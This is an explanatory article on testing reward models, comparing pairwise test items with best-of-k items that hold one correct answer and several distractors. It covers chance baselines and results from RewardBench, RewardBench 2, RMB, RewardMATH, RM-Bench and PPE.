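# Reward model test items with one correct answer and several wrong ones

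## What these test items are and how they differ from pairs

A reward model scores answers to prompts. Developers of language models use these scores to train the models and to select answers. In training by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and an optimizer then adjusts the language model so that it writes higher-scoring answers. In selection, the unchanged language model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the scores determine which one the user sees.

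Both jobs go badly if the scores are wrong, and finding that out through a full training run is expensive. So researchers test reward models directly, on prompts with answers that someone has already ranked. The usual test item has two answers, and a reward model gets the item right if it gives the better one the higher score. Since 2024, several benchmarks (public test sets with a fixed scoring method) have moved to items in which one correct answer has to outscore three or more wrong ones. This lowers the score that random guessing earns and makes an item harder to pass. Supporters also claim that the newer items better predict how a reward model will perform in use.

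### How a reward model learns from pairs

Reward models are trained on preference data. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the common procedure, in which labelers see a prompt and two answers and pick the one they prefer, though some projects have them rank four or more at a time. The preferred answer is called the chosen response, and the other is the rejected response. The reward model is usually a copy of a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number.

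The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, links that number to the labelers' choices:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $A$ and $B$ are two responses to it, and $r(x,A)$ and $r(x,B)$ are their scores. $P(A \succ B \mid x)$ is the probability that a judge prefers $A$ to $B$, and $e$ is the base of natural logarithms. If the scores are equal, the probability is one half. If $A$ scores 1 point higher than $B$, it is about 73%, and if $A$ scores 3 points higher, it is about 95%.

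Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimizing a penalty, $\log(1 + e^{r(x,\text{rejected}) - r(x,\text{chosen})})$, averaged over all the pairs. The penalty is about 0.05 when the chosen response scores 3 higher than the rejected one and about 3.05 when it scores 3 lower, so the pairs that the model gets badly wrong affect its parameters most.

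Only the difference between scores matters, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the predicted probability unchanged, as Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. A score of 4.5 therefore doesn't show by itself whether a response is good, and any accuracy test of this kind of model has to compare the scores of different responses to the same prompt.

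A trained reward model scores each response on its own, so a tester can compare two scores or ten. Training can also use more than two responses per prompt. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, labelers ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, and the developers split each ranking into all its possible pairs, which gives six pairs from four responses and 36 from nine. The textbook also describes a loss function that uses the whole ranking at once and reduces to Bradley-Terry when there are only two responses.

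Some reward models don't go through this training. A generative judge, for example, is a language model prompted to compare or rate answers, and its verdict replaces the score. It can pick the better of two answers. With four answers, it can either pick the best or rate each one separately, and the benchmarks below use both methods.

### The pairwise item

The original RewardBench (Lambert et al., 2024) uses the format that the others depart from. Each item has a prompt, a chosen response and one rejected response, also called a distractor, as in a multiple-choice exam. An item with one chosen response and one distractor is a pairwise item. The reward model scores the two responses independently. The item counts as a win if the chosen response scores higher, and accuracy is the percentage of wins.

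The four main sections contain 2,985 such items: 358 of ordinary chat, 456 of harder chat with trick questions, 740 on safety and 1,431 on reasoning. A fifth section, with half the weight of the others, reuses about 17,200 comparisons from older preference datasets. The code items, in six programming languages, pair a correct program with a buggy one. The mathematics items pair a human-written reference solution with a faulty solution from a language model. Many of the safety items pair a refusal with a harmful reply. Lambert and colleagues wanted each label to have a checkable reason. They assumed that a good reward model should always pick an answer that is better for a factual or otherwise clear reason.

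A pairwise item yields only one win or loss, and the result can depend on which wrong answer it contains. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an existing reward model scored three short answers about the Schrödinger's cat thought experiment. The correct answer, which named quantum superposition as the idea it illustrates, scored 4.48. The same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" is false, and it scored 4.47. A longer version of the false sentence scored 4.66. The reward model would therefore pass a pairwise item containing the short false answer by 0.01 points and fail one containing the longer version.

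### The best-of-k item

One response to that problem is to put all the distractors into the same item. A best-of-k item is a test item with k responses, of which one is chosen and k minus 1 are distractors. The pairwise item is the case k = 2. Under the strictest and most common scoring rule, the reward model passes only if the chosen response $c$ outscores every distractor $d_1, \dots, d_{k-1}$:

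$$r(x,c) > \max\{r(x,d_1), \dots, r(x,d_{k-1})\}$$

All-or-nothing accuracy is the share of items passed. If the three answers about Schrödinger's cat form a single item, the reward model fails it because it scores one false answer above the correct one. It gets no partial credit for scoring the other false answer below the correct one.

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) writes the same rule as a product. Each comparison between the winner and one loser counts 1 if the reward model gets it right and 0 if not, and the item's result is these values multiplied together, so one wrong comparison makes the result 0. The benchmark has both pairwise items and items made of a query, a winner and at least two losers. Because the product uses only pairwise comparisons, a best-of-k test also works for a generative judge that can only compare two answers at a time, by having it compare the winner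 with each loser in turn.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses k = 4 in all but one of its sections. The paper includes a sample item from the mathematics section. The question is what kind of triangle ABC is, given that its angles measure 27°, 73° and 80°. All three angles are below 90°, so the triangle is acute, and no two are equal, so it is scalene.

The chosen response works through these checks in order and concludes that ABC is an acute scalene triangle. All three distractors conclude that it is obtuse, meaning that one angle exceeds 90°. They get there by slightly different routes:

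- One goes through the angles as a list and states that 80° is greater than 90°.
- Another gives the correct definitions of acute and obtuse triangles, observes that 80° is the largest angle, and declares the triangle obtuse anyway.
- The last gives the definition of an obtuse triangle and then asserts that 80° is more than 90°.

Suppose a reward model gives the chosen response a score of 2.0 and the three distractors 1.5, 2.3 and 0.4 (invented numbers). The model fails the item because the second distractor outscores the chosen response, even though the other two score lower. A reward model whose scores depend on the final answer would pass. One whose scores rise with neat definitions could score the second distractor too high and still get the other two right. A pair would include only one of the three distractors, so it would reveal this weakness only if that distractor were the second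 one.

The three distractors share a wrong conclusion and nearly the same mistake, though, so a reward model that scores one above the correct answer has a fair chance of doing the same with the others.

### What random scores would earn

The chance baseline is the expected score of a reward model that judges at random. It is 50% for a pairwise item and 1/k for a best-of-k item under the all-or-nothing rule.

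Suppose the reward model gives each of the k responses a random score from the same distribution, regardless of content, and no two scores are equal. Each response is then equally likely to score highest, so the chosen response comes first with probability 1/k.

| Responses per item (k) | Distractors | Chance baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 3 | 25% |
| 10 | 9 | 10% |

A random scorer passes a four-response item 25% of the time. It wins the first comparison with probability ½, but the three comparisons are dependent because they all involve the chosen response's score. If the chosen response has beaten one distractor, its score is probably relatively high, and its probability of beating the next rises to ⅔. After two wins it rises to ¾. The probability of winning all three is therefore ½ × ⅔ × ¾, or ¼. Treating the comparisons as independent would give ½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5%, which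 is half the correct value.

The chance baseline depends on how many answers each item has, not on how hard the questions are. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardMATH, a benchmark with k = 10 in which each mathematics problem has one correct solution and nine incorrect ones. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) later reused its 483 problems but kept only one randomly picked incorrect solution for each. The problems and correct solutions stayed the same, but the chance baseline rose from 10% to 50%. An accuracy of 50% is therefore five times chance on the full set but no better than chance on the reduced one.

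The condition about ties matters because a judge that rates answers on a coarse scale can often give two responses the same score, whereas a reward model that outputs long decimals rarely will. The project page for *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* reports that most of the language models tried as judges gave all the solutions the same rating. The effect on a judge's score depends on how ties are counted. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), for example, counts a tie on a preference pair as an error, so a judge that rates everything alike scores zero, which is worse than guessing.

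### Best-of-N sampling is something else

The name "best-of-k" is easy to confuse with best-of-N sampling, which is a way of using a reward model, not testing one. Best-of-N sampling draws N answers from a language model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, without changing the language model's weights. The method dates back at least to *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI's question-answering system with a web browser. In that work, people preferred the best of 64 sampled answers to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time.

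Zhou and colleagues took the format of their test items from best-of-N sampling and call their collection of multi-response items a "Best-of-N test set". In both cases a reward model scores several responses, and only the top score counts. But whoever builds a test item fixes the candidates and their labels in advance and makes sure that exactly one is the chosen response. Sampling doesn't guarantee exactly one correct response. In the set-up of *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026), the N answers are drawn independently, and each may be correct or incorrect.

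If a language model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, only about 15% of random sets of four of its answers will contain exactly one correct answer and three wrong ones, like a best-of-4 item. About 69% will contain two or three correct answers. In about 13%, all four answers are correct, so any reward model will pick a correct one, and in about 3% none is correct, so no reward model can.

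Best-of-N sampling and best-of-4 items also differ in how often a random pick is right. If a model answers a prompt correctly 60% of the time, a random pick from its N sampled answers is also right 60% of the time, whether N is 4 or 400. On a best-of-4 item, a random pick is right 25% of the time, because only one of the four answers is correct. The number of answers in an item, k, doesn't have to match N. Malik and colleagues test reward models on items with four responses, but draw 16 answers per prompt in a separate experiment on best-of-N sampling.

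### Three positions on how to test

Researchers disagree about which format makes the better test. Malik and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, and Zhou and colleagues favour comparing one chosen response with several distractors because they think a single comparison is too easy or too narrow to show whether a reward model is reliable. Liu and colleagues keep pairs but either match the two responses closely in style or vary the style on purpose, so that choosing correctly depends on content. Evan Frick and colleagues, in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), sample all the candidates from a language model and check whether the one the reward model picks is correct.

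## The case for several wrong answers

One reason for adding wrong answers is that reward models had begun to pass nearly all the pairs. By late 2024, several of them passed more than 95% of the mathematics pairs in the original RewardBench. AIMS's *RewardBench*, a catalogue page from a Stanford lab with results for 118 models, lists the whole benchmark as saturated, meaning the best scores are bunched near the maximum. Developers can't learn much from such a test, because if two reward models score 96% and 97%, very few items are left that could show which is better.

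Supporters of best-of-k items also argue that reward models pass too many pairs by luck, that a single wrong answer contains only one kind of mistake, and that comparing two answers differs from picking the best of many.

### Headroom and luck

Malik and colleagues wanted RewardBench 2 to have a chance baseline of 25% because it gives developers more room to improve their scores and makes scores in hard domains more robust. With a higher baseline, a weak reward model could score close to chance in those domains.

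A simplified reward model shows the effect. Suppose it can judge a share $s$ of the items, always passes those, and guesses on the rest. Its expected accuracy on items with $k$ responses is

$$s + \frac{1-s}{k}$$

| Share of items it can judge | Pairs | Four responses | Ten responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| 60% | 80% | 70% | 64% |
| Gap between the two | 10 points | 15 points | 18 points |

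The weaker model gets 30 of its 70 points on pairs from lucky guesses, but only 6 of its 46 points on ten-response items. The gap between the same two models grows from 10 points on pairs to 18 on ten-response items. How reliably a tester can tell them apart also depends on the random error in each score.

Dividing items into those a reward model judges reliably and those it scores at random is a simplification. Real reward models often fail an item because some feature of a wrong answer, such as its length or confident tone, earns it a high score. Whether they pass then depends on which wrong answers the item includes, as with the answers about Schrödinger's cat.

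### One wrong answer is a small sample

Kim and colleagues designed RewardMATH to address this problem. They say a single comparison shows only an "isolated case" and warn against hasty generalization, the fallacy of drawing a broad conclusion from too few examples.

A test item with more wrong answers is more likely to expose a flaw in a reward model. Suppose, for illustration, that a reward model overrates one in ten of the wrong solutions that language models write for a problem. One wrong solution drawn at random will expose the flaw 10% of the time. If the draws are independent, three will expose it 27% of the time and nine will expose it 61% of the time.

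RewardMATH's problems come from MATH500, a 500-problem sample of a standard mathematics dataset. According to *Confidence as a Reward* (2025), 14 open and closed language models wrote the wrong solutions. GPT-4 rewrote the correct ones.

The rewriting addresses a separate complaint about RewardBench's mathematics pairs. People wrote the correct solutions and GPT-4 wrote the wrong ones. Because people often skip steps that language models spell out, the correct solutions tend to be shorter. A reward model could therefore pass by favouring solutions that are short or don't look machine-written, without checking any mathematics. Kim and colleagues also cite findings that about 20% of the annotations in PRM800K, the dataset behind these pairs, are wrong.

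*AceMath* (2024), a paper on language models and reward models for mathematics, reprints the October 2024 scores from the RewardMATH paper beside scores on RewardBench's mathematics pairs. The last two rows give scores for language models acting as judges.

| Reward model | RewardBench mathematics (chance 50%) | RewardMATH (chance 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.7% | 20.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 22.2% |
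| Internlm2-20b-reward | 95.1% | 34.0% |
| Internlm2-7b-reward | 94.9% | 37.3% |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 94.4% | 17.2% |
| GPT-4o | 72.5% | 26.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.7% | 15.3% |

The models' ranking changes along with their scores. ArmoRM is 26 points ahead of GPT-4o on the pairs but more than 5 points behind it on RewardMATH. Kim and colleagues report a larger reversal, in which Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b, one of the top reward models on RewardBench, scored lower on RewardMATH than the model that came last on RewardBench. Apart from the GPT-4 family, most of the language models they tried as judges scored close to zero.

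Lucky guesses explain almost none of the drop in ArmoRM's score. Under the guessing model above, its 98.7% on pairs would mean that it can judge 97.4% of the items, so it would score 97.7% with ten responses. The responses must therefore be harder to tell apart. On every item that ArmoRM failed, it scored the correct solution above at most eight of the nine wrong ones. It therefore got at most 91.2% of its comparisons on RewardMATH right, and the figure may be much lower. The number of wrong solutions matters too. If the nine comparisons were independent, a reward model that got 84% of them right would pass only about 21% of the items.

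A result in *AceMath* also suggests that the human-written solutions affect scores. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B, a process reward model (one that scores the steps of a solution), got only 78.5% on the RewardBench pairs, but its 51.3% on RewardMATH was well above the score of every model in the table. The paper's explanation is that human-written solutions may lack the reasoning steps such a model needs.

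A benchmark of pairs could also fix the problem with human-written solutions, by using correct solutions that resemble model output. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* got such pairs when it kept one wrong solution for each RewardMATH problem. The complaint about human-written solutions is therefore a reason to match the responses better, and only the complaint about isolated cases is a reason to add more of them.

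Scores on RewardMATH rose quickly. In December 2024, two 72-billion-parameter reward models, Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B and AceMath-72B-RM, reached 68.5% and 68.9%, nearly double the best score in the October table.

### Choosing from a list

Zhou and colleagues argue that a reward model's role in training is to reward high-quality responses, and that pairwise accuracy doesn't test this directly because it covers only a choice between two responses. They modelled their lists on best-of-N sampling, where a single overrated answer can spoil the result.

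Suppose a language model writes 16 answers, of which one is correct, and the reward model has a 95% chance of scoring the correct answer above any given wrong one. The reward model will pass 95% of pairwise tests, but if the 15 comparisons are independent, it will pick the correct answer from the full set only 46% of the time. A developer who saw only the pairwise score would expect far better results than users would get. This example favours the case for testing with several wrong answers, since real samples often contain more than one correct answer.

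RMB covers a much wider range of requests than RewardMATH. Its roughly 3,200 prompts come mainly from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Zhou and colleagues sorted the prompts into 37 scenarios that test helpfulness and 12 that test harmlessness. They collected responses from 14 language models, chosen to span public leaderboards from top to bottom.

For each query, GPT-4 first listed five key features that a response should have, then rated each response on a 5-point scale according to how well it satisfied them. In the harmlessness scenarios, the grading considered more than whether a response refused, because one harmless response can be better than another. For example, a reply to someone who mentions self-harm should show care as well as caution.

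In RMB, a response can be a winner if GPT-4 rated it higher than at least two other responses to the same query, which become its losers. One query can supply several winners, each with its own list of losers. A loser may therefore be an acceptable response, whereas every distractor in RewardMATH is a wrong solution.

The ratings are also less certain than the answer to a mathematics problem. Zhou and colleagues had three people compare the responses in a random sample of 200 pairs. GPT-4's preferences matched theirs 75.4% of the time on helpfulness and 78.0% on harmlessness. For the labels in the original RewardBench, agreement was about the same on helpfulness, at 74.8%, and higher on harmlessness, at 89.1%. Disputed labels do more damage in a list than in a pair, because a reward model has to agree with every label in the list to pass.

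In RMB's 2024 results, GPT-4o had the highest overall score, 73.8%, an average across lists and pairs for both helpfulness and harmlessness. On the lists alone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led on helpfulness with 70.5%, and GPT-4o led on harmlessness with 68.2%. Llama 2 70B Chat came last on both, with 28.9% and 24.9%. Nearly every model scored higher on the pairs than on the lists.

GPT-4o's first place warrants some caution because GPT-4 Turbo, an earlier GPT-4 model, supplied the ratings. The two models may favor similar responses for reasons that have little to do with quality, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet still beat GPT-4o on the helpfulness lists.

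The results also show why a wide range of scenarios is useful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 70.5% on the helpfulness lists but 51.8% on the harmlessness lists, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 53.6% and 29.9%. A test of helpfulness alone would not have revealed these gaps, however many wrong answers each item had.

### RewardBench 2 and its six domains

RewardBench 2 combines several responses per item with new prompts and, in most domains, labels based on correctness instead of taste. Malik and colleagues wanted new prompts because they were worried about contamination. Earlier benchmarks had often borrowed prompts from the tests that developers use to evaluate finished language models, so a reward model might do well on both because its developers had trained or tuned on the same material. About 70% of the new benchmark's prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, and the team found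 no overlap between its prompts and 20 widely used evaluations.

The benchmark has 1,865 prompts. The last column gives the highest score any reward model reached in each domain, according to the paper's table of top models.

| Domain | Prompts | Chosen response | Distractors | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Accurate | Contain factual errors | 87.2% |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys an added constraint | Break the constraint | 66.3% |
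| Math | 183 | Correct | Incorrect | 89.8% |
| Safety | 450 | Declines as the safety rules require | Comply when they shouldn't | 96.9% |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question | Drift off the question | 98.4% |
| Ties | 102 | Any of several correct answers | Incorrect answers | 90.6% |

Ties is the only domain that doesn't use the four-response format. Its prompts, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", have many correct answers, and its score also depends on how far apart the reward model rates those answers.

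The team used different methods to make sure that the distractors were worse. For factuality, GPT-4o first sorted responses into accurate and inaccurate ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of the four responses in each item, and the team threw out the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed. People checked every Math and Safety item by hand.

To create the Focus distractors, a language model slightly rewrites the user's question, and the answer to the rewritten question serves as a distractor for the original. For example, one user asked for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The distractors are fluent and informative, but they discuss the bombings' effects on international relations, their environmental impact and the shift in American public opinion instead of answering the question.

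In the precise instruction-following domain, Malik and colleagues added a constraint to each prompt, such as "Answer without the letter u", and used a small program to check whether each response obeyed it. A poor answer that obeys the constraint isn't clearly better than an excellent one that ignores it, so they took all four responses in an item from the same language model to keep the quality similar. They also removed some of the strictest constraints, including one that made each word begin with the next letter of the alphabet.

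The final score is the unweighted mean of the six domain scores, so each item in a smaller domain counts for more. One precise instruction-following item affects the final score about three times as much as one Focus item.

### How far scores fell

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has the highest mean in the paper's table, at 84.1%. Two versions of LMUnit, a language-model judge from Contextual AI, follow with 82.1% and 80.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model prompted to judge, scored 79.5%. Malik and colleagues tested each language model both on picking the best response and on rating responses, and reported the higher score.

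Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original. The paper lists both scores for 17 reward models that the team trained, and the average difference is 20.2 points.

The scores are also more spread out on RewardBench 2, as supporters of the format would hope. Three of the 17 models are weak ones included on purpose. The other 14 range from 76.2% to 89.3% on the original benchmark (about 13 points) and from 49.8% to 72.6% on RewardBench 2 (about 23 points). Under the guessing model, moving from two responses to four stretches differences by half, which would turn 13 points into roughly 20. The lower chance baseline could therefore account for most of the extra spread, though the comparison is rough because the prompts and domains also changed.

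The wider spread mostly didn't change the ranking. Across all 17 reward models, scores on the two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.97, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship. The three weak models inflate that figure because they score badly on both. Still, a developer choosing among these models would have reached much the same shortlist with the original pairs.

Scores on the two benchmarks agree less for reward models from other developers. Malik and colleagues suspect that some of those developers tuned their models to the original RewardBench, which would raise scores there without improving the models in general. New prompts address that problem whether an item has two responses or four.

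### Which domains had headroom

Precise instruction following was by far the hardest domain. Of the 21 reward models in the paper's table, 14 passed fewer than half of the domain's items, and the lowest passed 35.0%, only 10 points above chance. The best model overall, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, passed 66.3%. The paper's introduction reports that leading models scored below 40% in this domain, which conflicts with the table, possibly because stronger models were added to it later.

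The weak scores are striking because a short program can check the constraints. One item asks for an emoji at the end of every sentence. The wrong responses explain the word "politics" in much the same way as the chosen one and include emojis, but not after every sentence, so a reward model that responds to general quality has little basis for preferring the chosen response.

Models also had room to improve in Factuality and Math. General-purpose language models did best in Math, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.8% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 85.2%. No other reward model in the table scored above 77.6%.

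Safety and Focus, which together contain just over half of the benchmark's prompts, were already close to saturated. In each, 17 of the 21 reward models scored above 90%, even though every item had three wrong answers. Adding wrong answers lowers the score a reward model would get by guessing, but it doesn't make an item hard if the model can easily reject all of them.

These standings date from 2025, since the latest date in the table's model names is May of that year. Newer reward models may have closed much of the gap in precise instruction following, factuality and mathematics. The gap in Safety and Focus was already small.

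## The cases for pairs and for candidate sets sampled from a model

The near-perfect scores on Safety and Focus suggest that the quality of the wrong answers matters more than their number. Benchmark builders can respond by putting their effort into one well-chosen wrong answer, which is the argument for pairs. Alternatively, instead of choosing wrong answers, they can have a language model write a batch of answers and check whether the reward model picks a correct one.

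### Pairs fit the data

Preference data often starts as pairs. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a user enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous language models and votes for one. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* introduced the benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), and one half of it consists of 16,038 of these votes. Turning a vote into a best-of-4 item would require two more answers to the same prompt and a new judgment of them, probably from someone other than the original user.

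Reward models also learn from pairs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says pairwise comparisons remain in use because they are simple and fit naturally with probabilistic choice models such as Bradley-Terry. The experiments in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) use only pairwise preference data. *AceMath*, like InstructGPT, broke larger sets of answers into pairs. It gathered six solutions to each mathematics problem, and its training loss compared every correct solution with every incorrect one, so three of each would give nine pairs.

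A pairwise test therefore checks, on new prompts, the same skill that training was meant to teach, so it is a good way to find out whether training worked. This match with training is a weaker reason to expect the score to predict how well the model performs in use, because picking one answer out of 16 is a different task.

### What it costs to check an answer

Someone has to confirm that the chosen response is better and that each distractor is worse, and this checking can eliminate most of the prompts. For the chat section of RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues started with 519 prompts about facts. GPT-4o wrote an answer to each, and a jailbreak prompt (one that gets around a model's training) then made it insert factual errors. People checked that the first answer was right and that the second contained errors. The team dropped the prompt if either answer failed, which left 183 prompts, or 35%.

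Items with more answers would be discarded more often. If correct and wrong answers were equally likely to fail, and failed independently, each would pass about 59% of the time. An item with one correct answer and three wrong ones would survive only 12% of the time, leaving about 64 prompts. A builder could avoid most of those losses by replacing the wrong answers that failed, but people would have to check the replacements too.

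Automatic labels are cheaper but less reliable when the answers are close in quality, which is where a test is most useful. *VA-Judger* (2026), a paper on reward models for generated video with sound, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on only 60% of 200 hard pairs. The team had annotators label all 9,146 hard pairs instead.

People also disagree. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a set of 1,331 pairs on legal tasks with long questions and answers, reports about 80% agreement between people in a double-blind check of 5% of the pairs. If people agreed 80% of the time on each of three independent comparisons, they would agree on all three only 51% of the time.

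Pairs aren't always faster to label, though. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that ranking five responses is faster than judging all ten possible pairs separately. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), which deals with reward models for robots, notes that a longer list contains more comparisons but may also include items too similar for the labeler (in that work, a vision-language model) to order easily.

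A test item doesn't need a full ranking. When answers are labeled only "correct" or "incorrect", the amount of checking depends on the number of answers. Checking four answers is enough for either two pairs on different prompts or one best-of-4 item, which gives three comparisons on a single prompt. The best-of-4 item is more useful only if its three comparisons provide different information. In the triangle example from RewardBench 2, the comparisons were mostly redundant because all three distractors contained nearly the same mistake.

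The cost argument for pairs is strongest where only specialists can judge the replies. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling based on cognitive behavioural therapy, pairs a counsellor's original reply with one reply from a language model. It excludes poor replies that were too easy to reject. Three licensed practitioners then judged 200 of the pairs and preferred the counsellor's reply in 86%, 92% and 94% of them.

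The stated purpose of this design is to test whether a reward model can recover a clinically grounded reply in a competitive setting, without trying to cover every good strategy. That is a good reason for having one chosen response, since a counsellor could reasonably say many things, but it doesn't explain having only one rejected response. However, a practitioner would have to read each additional rejected response and judge it worse than the counsellor's reply, which gets harder as the rejected responses get better.

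### Changing one thing at a time

A pair can also isolate a single difference. Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether reward models respond to an answer's content or its presentation. They used GPT-4o to write both answers in each pair, except for the harmful replies in the safety section, which came from an uncensored version of Llama. A reward model therefore can't get most pairs right just by recognizing the stronger language model's writing.

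The team then makes three versions of each answer: a short one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Three chosen versions and three rejected versions give nine pairs for each prompt:

| Chosen version | Against short rejected | Against detailed rejected | Against detailed rejected with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Normal | Hard | Hard |
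| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In the normal cells, the two answers have the same style. In the easy cells, the correct answer has the more elaborate style, so a reward model that simply gives higher scores to long, well-formatted text will do well. In the hard cells, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Chance is 50% in every cell and for the average of all nine. The control is imperfect because GPT-4o makes the short version by summarizing the detailed one, which removes content as well as words.

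The 2024 results include some very different reward models with similar averages:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| BTRM_Qwen2_7b_0613 | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% | 64.9% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct-v1.0 | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |

BTRM and SOLAR have almost the same accuracy on average and in the normal cells, where style can't help. But from the easy cells to the hard ones, BTRM's accuracy falls by 56 points, while SOLAR's rises by 12. BTRM tends to favour the elaborate answer, and SOLAR slightly favours the plain one. A developer who trained with BTRM would have good reason to worry about long, heavily formatted output.

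Suppose a tester turned each prompt into one all-or-nothing item, which a reward model passes only if every chosen version outscores every rejected version. A model can't pass more items than it passes in its worst cell, so BTRM would score at most 34.5% and SOLAR at most 57.5%. The separate cells show that the two models err in opposite directions. The all-or-nothing scores wouldn't show this, even if they were far apart, and the plain average doesn't either.

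The 50% baseline also makes a consistent bias easy to spot. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 28.4% on the hard mathematics pairs, in which the wrong solution has the more elaborate style, so it preferred the wrong solution almost three-quarters of the time. On best-of-4 items, where chance is 25%, the same score would be slightly above chance.

None of this requires an item to have only two answers. RM-Bench has three rejected versions per prompt, and a tester could combine them with one chosen version to make a best-of-4 item. The three rejected versions contain the same mistake, though, so the item would cover several styles but only one error. RM-Bench is a reason to match the answers closely and record each comparison separately, and a tester can do both with more than two answers.

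### Letting a model write the wrong answers

Supporters of sampled sets object that many benchmarks obtain wrong answers by altering a correct answer or its prompt to force an error. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, this biases how errors look and where they occur. The paper instead proposes collecting "unforced" errors, which language models make when trying to answer correctly.

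The objection applies to the chat section of RM-Bench, where a jailbreak prompt produced the errors, and to the Focus section of RewardBench 2, where the wrong responses answer a rewritten question. It applies much less to the mathematics and code items in RM-Bench, which pair a correct and an incorrect solution chosen from several that GPT-4o wrote for each problem.

Sampled sets also reproduce the mix of answers that a reward model faces in use, in which several, one or none may be correct. When several are correct, the reward model can misjudge some of them and still select a correct one, which isn't possible in a best-of-k item with exactly one correct answer.

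For the sampled half of PPE, Evan Frick's team took prompts from five existing tests whose answers a program can check. The tests cover general knowledge, mathematics, graduate-level science, Python programming and instruction following. Four language models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Claude 3 Haiku, each answered up to 500 prompts per test, 32 times per prompt. After filtering, the benchmark has 2,555 prompts and 81,760 answers, each labeled correct or incorrect. Checking that many answers by hand would have been very expensive, so this approach depends on an automatic checker.

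### How to read a best-of-K curve

With 32 labelled answers per prompt, a tester can simulate best-of-N sampling at any size up to 32. PPE does this for every size and plots the results as a best-of-K curve. Here K is the number of answers drawn, the N of best-of-N sampling. The height of the curve is

$$\mathbb{E}_{S_K}\left[g\left(\arg\max_{s \in S_K} \hat{R}(s)\right)\right]$$

$S_K$ is a random set of K answers to a prompt, and $\hat{R}(s)$ is the reward model's score for answer $s$. The $\arg\max$ picks the answer with the highest score, and $g$ is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random sets, so the curve shows how often the highest-scoring of K answers is correct.

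An invented example with two prompts shows how such a curve can rise and then fall. Each prompt has four answers, two correct and two wrong. From highest to lowest, the reward model ranks the first prompt's answers correct, wrong, correct, wrong, and the second prompt's answers wrong, correct, correct, wrong.

| Answers drawn (K) | First prompt | Second prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
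| 2 | 67% | 50% | 58% |
| 3 | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| 4 | 100% | 0% | 50% |

With only one answer, the reward model has no choice to make, so the curve starts at the language model's own accuracy. On the second prompt, the reward model picks the overrated wrong answer whenever it is drawn, which happens more often as the draws get larger. When all four answers are present, the reward model always picks that wrong answer.

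PPE reduces each curve to three numbers. The maximum score is the curve's highest point, which is 58% in the example. The end score is its value at the largest K, 50% here and at K = 32 in the benchmark. The third is the error against the ground truth:

$$\frac{1}{32}\sum_{K=1}^{32}\mathbb{E}_{S_K}\left[\left(g\left(\arg\max_{s \in S_K} \hat{R}(s)\right) - \max_{s \in S_K} g(s)\right)^2\right]$$

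Because $g$ is always 0 or 1, the squared difference is 1 when the reward model picks a wrong answer from a set that contained a correct one, and 0 otherwise, including when the set has no correct answer. The error is therefore the share of sets where the reward model misses an available correct answer, averaged over all values of K. In the example, with K running only from 1 to 4, the error is about 0.31.

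A real example is InternLM2-7B-Reward choosing among Claude 3 Haiku's answers, with results averaged over the five tests. All reward models have the same score at K = 1, because there is only one answer to choose. That score is at most 46.7%, since one crude baseline never scored higher than that on Haiku's answers. InternLM2's score peaks at 56.5%, so selection adds about 10 points or more at its best, but the score falls to 46.2% by K = 32. The error is 0.253, which means that the model missed an available correct answer about a quarter of the time.

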